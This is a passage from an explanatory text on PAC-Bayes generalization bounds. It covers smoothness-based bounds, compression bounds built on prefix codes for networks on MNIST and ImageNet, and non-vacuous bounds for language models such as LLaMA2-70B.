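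- The loss has a slope of at most ℓ with respect to the network's scores, and this slope changes at a rate of at most β. The 0-1 loss does not qualify, so they use a smooth loss that is at least 1 whenever the label is wrong.
- The scores are twice continuously differentiable in the weights, and their first and second derivatives satisfy certain limits for every permitted μ, including after the addition of noise. ReLU networks do not qualify, because the ReLU function has a kink at zero.
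- Q is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ for every weight, and the Jensen gap is never larger than σ²b in absolute value, for some constant b.

For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(μ) ≤ r(μ) + (2√π · ρσ/√n) · √(β²J + ℓ²H) + 8σ²b · √(2 ln(8/δ)/n) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

J and H measure flatness by summarising the squared first and second derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights, averaged over the training examples. A smaller σ reduces the two terms that bound the penalty for using one fixed network, but it raises the KL, which is ‖μ‖²/(2σ²) for a prior centred at zero with the same width.

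If σ, J and H stay bounded, all the terms added to r(μ) vanish as n grows, unlike the residual term of Banerjee and colleagues. The bound can also use the training loss itself, whereas gradient descent cannot directly minimise the share of margins below γ. For linear classifiers on MNIST, a version with the kl inverse was tighter than a standard Rademacher bound at every plotted value of ρ.

The results for neural networks are much weaker. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained erf networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and compared their bound with the margin bound of Biggs and Guedj. At the true sample size, both bounds equalled 1. To see any difference, they evaluated the formulas as if there were 6 billion examples when varying the batch size, and 100 billion when varying the width. They also replaced the required limits on the derivatives with the largest values observed during training,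 so the numbers are not guarantees for any sample size.

The table shows the approximate effect of doubling the width, calculated from the exponents they fitted.

| Learning rate | Margin bound | Smoothness bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +69% | +21% | −3% |
| 0.05 | +37% | +30% | −7% |

The smoothness bound grew more slowly, but both bounds rose while the test error fell slightly. When the batch size doubled at the lower learning rate, the margin bound fell by about 9% and the smoothness bound rose by about 6%, while the test error hardly changed. The smoothness bound therefore scales better with width, but neither method gives a usable certificate here.

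### A posterior on one coded network

All these methods need an extra argument because Q spreads its mass over many networks. If Q puts all its mass on one network h, the randomised network is h, the majority vote gives h's label, and the mean weights are h's weights. The three predictors are then the same, so one certificate applies to all three. The learner can also compute the training error exactly, without sampling.

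A Gaussian prior rules this out because it makes the KL infinite, but a prior on a list of networks does not. The KL is then

KL(Q‖P) = ln( 1/P(h) ).

A binary code provides such a prior if no codeword is the beginning of another. The values 2^(−b), where b is the length of a network's codeword in bits, then add up to at most 1 over all networks, so they can serve as prior probabilities. A network with a b-bit codeword has a KL of at most b · ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit. The code must be fixed before anyone sees the data, but the learner may then choose any network that the code can describe.

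The code must be very short. With 60,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, a certificate of 5% allows a KL of at most about 3,070, or roughly 550 bytes for the entire network. Without compression, Dziugaite and Roy's smaller networks take more than a million bytes.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used existing compression methods to shorten the code. They set most weights to zero and rounded the others to a small set of values. The code then lists the positions of the non-zero weights, the permitted values and the value each non-zero weight takes. On MNIST, they kept 1.5% of the weights of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, and compressed the network to 8.1 KiB.

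Their best results are nevertheless for randomised networks. After compression, they added Gaussian noise to the non-zero weights, which hardly affected accuracy. Q then covers many similar networks instead of selecting one, which lowers the KL divergence. For LeNet-5, the reduction was equivalent to 1.88 KiB, and the error bound was 46%. Without the noise, the code length alone would give a bound of about 54%, even if the network made no training errors.

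### ImageNet

ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, so random guessing has an error of 99.9%. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, already had a compressed version of 0.47 MiB, whose code gives a KL of about 2.7 million, more than twice the number of images. Zhou and colleagues obtained a certificate of 98.6% for this deterministic network. They obtained 96.5% for a pruned version of MobileNet, another small network, with noise in its weights. The majority vote over the noisy networks has no useful certificate, because twice 96.5% exceeds 100%.

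*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* reduced the code lengths by training networks in a low-dimensional subspace of the weights. It gave the first non-vacuous bounds for Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without learned priors. The table includes its results for the other two datasets. For networks with noise, the size accounts for the saving.

| Dataset | Certified network | Size | Certificate |
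|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Compressed LeNet-5 with noise | 6.23 KiB | 46% |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 trained in a subspace | 0.38 KB | 11.55% |
| ImageNet | Compressed SqueezeNet | 0.47 MiB | 98.6% |
| ImageNet | Compressed MobileNet with noise | 350 KiB | 96.5% |
| ImageNet | MobileViT trained in a subspace | 46.3 KB | 94.1% |

The size of the MobileViT network fell much more than its certificate. With the kl inverse, a 46.3 KB code gives a certificate of 94.1% only if the network misclassifies about three quarters of the training images, so the certified network is probably far less accurate than an ordinary MobileViT. Zhou and colleagues had calculated that a 30 KiB network with a training error of 10% and a test error of 30% would have a sharp bound. The kl inverse gives a bound of about 33% for such a network. The difficulty is compressing a network to that size without losing accuracy.

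Zhou and colleagues also tested whether networks that overfit are harder to compress. They trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels and then removed weights. Every network could lose half its weights with almost no effect on training accuracy, even when trained on entirely random labels. When more weights were removed, training accuracy fell faster for networks trained with more random labels. They also proved that a learning method that overfits on average must produce networks that need long codes on average.

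### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, has no upper limit. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) limited the loss with prediction smoothing, which keeps every token's probability above a small minimum. They also developed SubLoRA, which trains only a small number of parameters, to shorten the code that describes the model. Together these methods gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, including some with nearly a billion parameters. The larger models were more compressible and had better bounds.

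These bounds treat whole documents as the independent examples, because the tokens within a document depend on each other. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead, using martingales, a standard tool for sequences in which each step depends on the earlier ones. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, stored at 2 bits each, and is trained on a trillion tokens in a billion documents. The KL is about 97 billion nats, which is 97 per document but only 0.097 per token.

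The larger count allows much milder compression. Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, partly by rounding the weights after training. They point out that earlier bounds covered heavily compressed models that wrote poor text, whereas theirs cover models that people use. The guarantee concerns predicting tokens from the preceding text, so it does not measure the truth or usefulness of a complete answer.

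A compression bound covers only the compressed network. Adding a bound on how often the compressed and original networks disagree extends it to the original, as *Bound to Disagree* did with its stand-ins. This would not help with the MobileViT result on ImageNet, because the compressed network is wrong on three quarters of the images and so must often disagree with the original, which is usually right.
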